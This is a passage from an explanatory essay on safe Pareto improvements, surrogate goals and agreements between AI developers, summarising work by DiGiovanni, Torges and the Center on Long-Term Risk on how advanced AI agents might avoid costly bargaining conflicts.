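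In the division of 10, no Nash equilibrium gives either agent less than 0, because an agent can always demand nothing. The guarantee therefore protects the agents from miscoordination, not from bad equilibria. DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that miscoordination is a realistic concern even for advanced agents that can make conditional commitments. As in a commitment race, B may prefer to commit without looking at A's program, because the program could demand more from an opponent that looked first and so probably intends to adapt. B cannot rely on A's past behaviour either, because A may act differently when the stakes are higher.

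DiGiovanni concludes that researchers should ask which beliefs agents could plausibly have about each other, rather than which equilibrium they will play. This answers part of the sceptic's argument, because researchers can sometimes identify an incentive and design something that works despite it, even if they cannot predict what any particular pair of agents will demand.

### What the guarantee assumes

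The guarantee requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish it for extending its list. The argument for this is that A can withhold the fallback from any opponent that bargains harder against agents who renegotiate, so B has no reason to bargain harder.

DiGiovanni reports two objections in the April agenda. First, an opponent may ignore the details of A's program, notice only that A uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more from every agent that does. Second, the published algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, even to opponents that have become more aggressive, so they have little to lose by being aggressive. DiGiovanni expects that a conditional offer would solve the second problem but has not yet confirmed that the formal argument works.

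The theorem also assumes that the players commit independently, know each other's payoffs and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni mentions unpublished work suggesting that the core argument may hold without independent commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework has an earlier gap. The players may not choose an improvement on the default instructions, because a third set could suit one of them better.

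Even if all these problems have solutions, agents may demand more because they expect conflict to be milder. Suppose A can demand 5, which it is sure B will accept, or 8, which B may refuse. If refusal leads to a conflict that gives A −20, demanding 8 is worthwhile only if B is more than 89% likely to accept. If the conflict gives A 0, a likelihood above 62.5% is enough.

Suppose that both agents would have demanded 5, but demand 8 because they know about the fallback. They end up worse off than if the fallback had never existed, and may get as little as 0 each instead of 5. The fallback is still "safe" in the sense used here, which only means that they are better off than if they had made the same demands without it. The sceptic's worry therefore applies to safe Pareto improvements too, because their overall effect depends on whether they change what agents demand.

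DiGiovanni expects an agent to refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement if its participation would encourage the other agent to demand more, and discusses two conditions that might reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. For example, an agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance that the other would not.

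The best time for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal could depend on which condition matters. An agent that already cares about the worthless file has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because threats against the file could hurt it. If it sets its demands before adopting the goal, it lacks that reason, because it knows that any threats will target something it does not yet value.

Researchers can partly test this before superintelligent agents exist. They could tell an AI agent in half of its negotiations that a harmless fallback will replace conflict, then check whether it demands more in those negotiations. Later agents might behave differently, but the test would show whether the problem arises in practice and whether a proposed remedy reduces it.

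### Keeping the option open

In the April agenda, DiGiovanni says that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. If so, work on them today matters only in the remaining cases. DiGiovanni thinks these cases still deserve attention because the stakes are high and because people or early AIs might remove the option by mistake.

For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. Developers could make an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, published in November 2026, DiGiovanni still expects that advanced AIs will most likely be better placed than people to implement these improvements, partly because they will be better at making commitments, so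 the aim for now is mainly to avoid obstructing them.

The agenda includes plans to test current models for clear mistakes, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni cautions that these mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is uncertain how well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones. If the tests are uninformative, the Center on Long-Term Risk would put more effort into theory and into preparing AI systems to help with the research. DiGiovanni has found so far that models reason poorly about the concepts involved, even with a lot of background material.

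Attempts to keep the option open could also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an intervention that makes AIs so wary of commitments that they delay the ones that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement. The Center tries to limit this risk by correcting specific reasoning errors instead of changing how models bargain in general.

In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that the equivalent of about two and a half people worked full time on safe Pareto improvements. It also reported that the idea had broad support among people who had thought a lot about conflict risks, although they may be more sympathetic to it than most researchers. One researcher who commented on the agenda had prioritised other work for lack of good ways to make progress, and asked for a list of concrete situations in which safe Pareto improvements would help.

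### Agreements between developers

Safe Pareto improvements limit the damage when agents make incompatible demands. To make such demands less likely, Torges proposes that developers coordinate before their systems meet, either by giving separate systems compatible ways of bargaining or by building a single system together. Compatible systems might share a formula for weighing each side's interests, or learn from human trainers who follow the same instructions about which bargaining behaviour to approve.

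Torges thinks developers will find this easier than their systems would, because the developers know less about whom each arrangement favours. Suppose two developers must choose between training standards X and Y. Under X, one system will get 7 and the other 3, and Y reverses the payoffs. If the developers choose different standards, the systems will fight and get −20 each.

Agents that know which system X favours have 4 at stake in the choice between X and Y. A developer that is only 60% sure that X favours its own system expects 5.4 from X and 4.6 from Y, so it has 0.8 at stake. But failing to agree would leave it more than 24 worse off than either standard would. If it is only 50% sure, it has no reason to prefer either standard, and talking should be enough to settle which one to use.

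Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding catastrophe than about getting a somewhat larger share of an enormous gain. They may also not know what the best possible deals are. Torges cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators with this uncertainty have more reason to look for mutual gains and less reason to manoeuvre for a larger share. They may settle for a deal that wastes some possible gains, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

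Torges accepts the objection that choosing between X and Y is another bargaining problem. In the simple model, the developers are playing Bach or Stravinsky, so they can count on coordinating only if one is far enough ahead to choose first. In a close race, they may have to choose at the same time. If they release one version after another, each may hold out for its preferred standard, hoping the other will give way later.

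Developers may also know more about whom an arrangement favours than Torges assumes. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The following month, Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argued that China would reject any agreement on the pace of AI development that left it permanently in second place. Such an agreement has more obvious winners and losers than a technical standard for bargaining, but governments that expect to stay ahead or behind may judge even a technical standard by its effect on their position. Torges's argument therefore probably works best early on and for arrangements whose effects are hard to foresee.

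Torges expects an agreement between developers on compatible features to largely enforce itself, because breaking it harms both sides. This depends on how the systems respond to violations. Suppose the developers agree that each system will demand half of the 10, and one secretly trains its system to demand 6. If the other system insists on 5, they fight and both lose. But if it accepts 4 to avoid a fight, the developer that cheated gains. The agreement therefore needs to cover both what each system demands at the start and what it does if its counterpart breaks the rules.

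A joint system would remove bargaining between the developers' systems and make it harder for a developer to back out later. Torges considers it the better option for humanity, at least in terms of conflict, but doubts that developers would choose it. They would have to merge their organisations and settle whose goals the system serves. Torges knows of no case in which rivals built one system instead of several to solve a coordination problem, whereas agreements on common standards are widespread.

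Developers could also test their systems against each other before releasing them. This might lead them to fix incompatibilities without first agreeing on what causes them. But if every new system has to work with the existing ones, later developers must adapt to whoever came first, which Torges warns could intensify the race to deploy.

Developers may find it easier to agree on what happens after a clash than on how to divide the resource. Two developers who disagree about whether 7:3 or 3:7 is fair could both prefer a fallback of (0, 0) to a fight with payoffs of (−20, −20). The developer whose system was more willing to risk a fight might still object, fearing that the fallback would encourage its rival to demand more.
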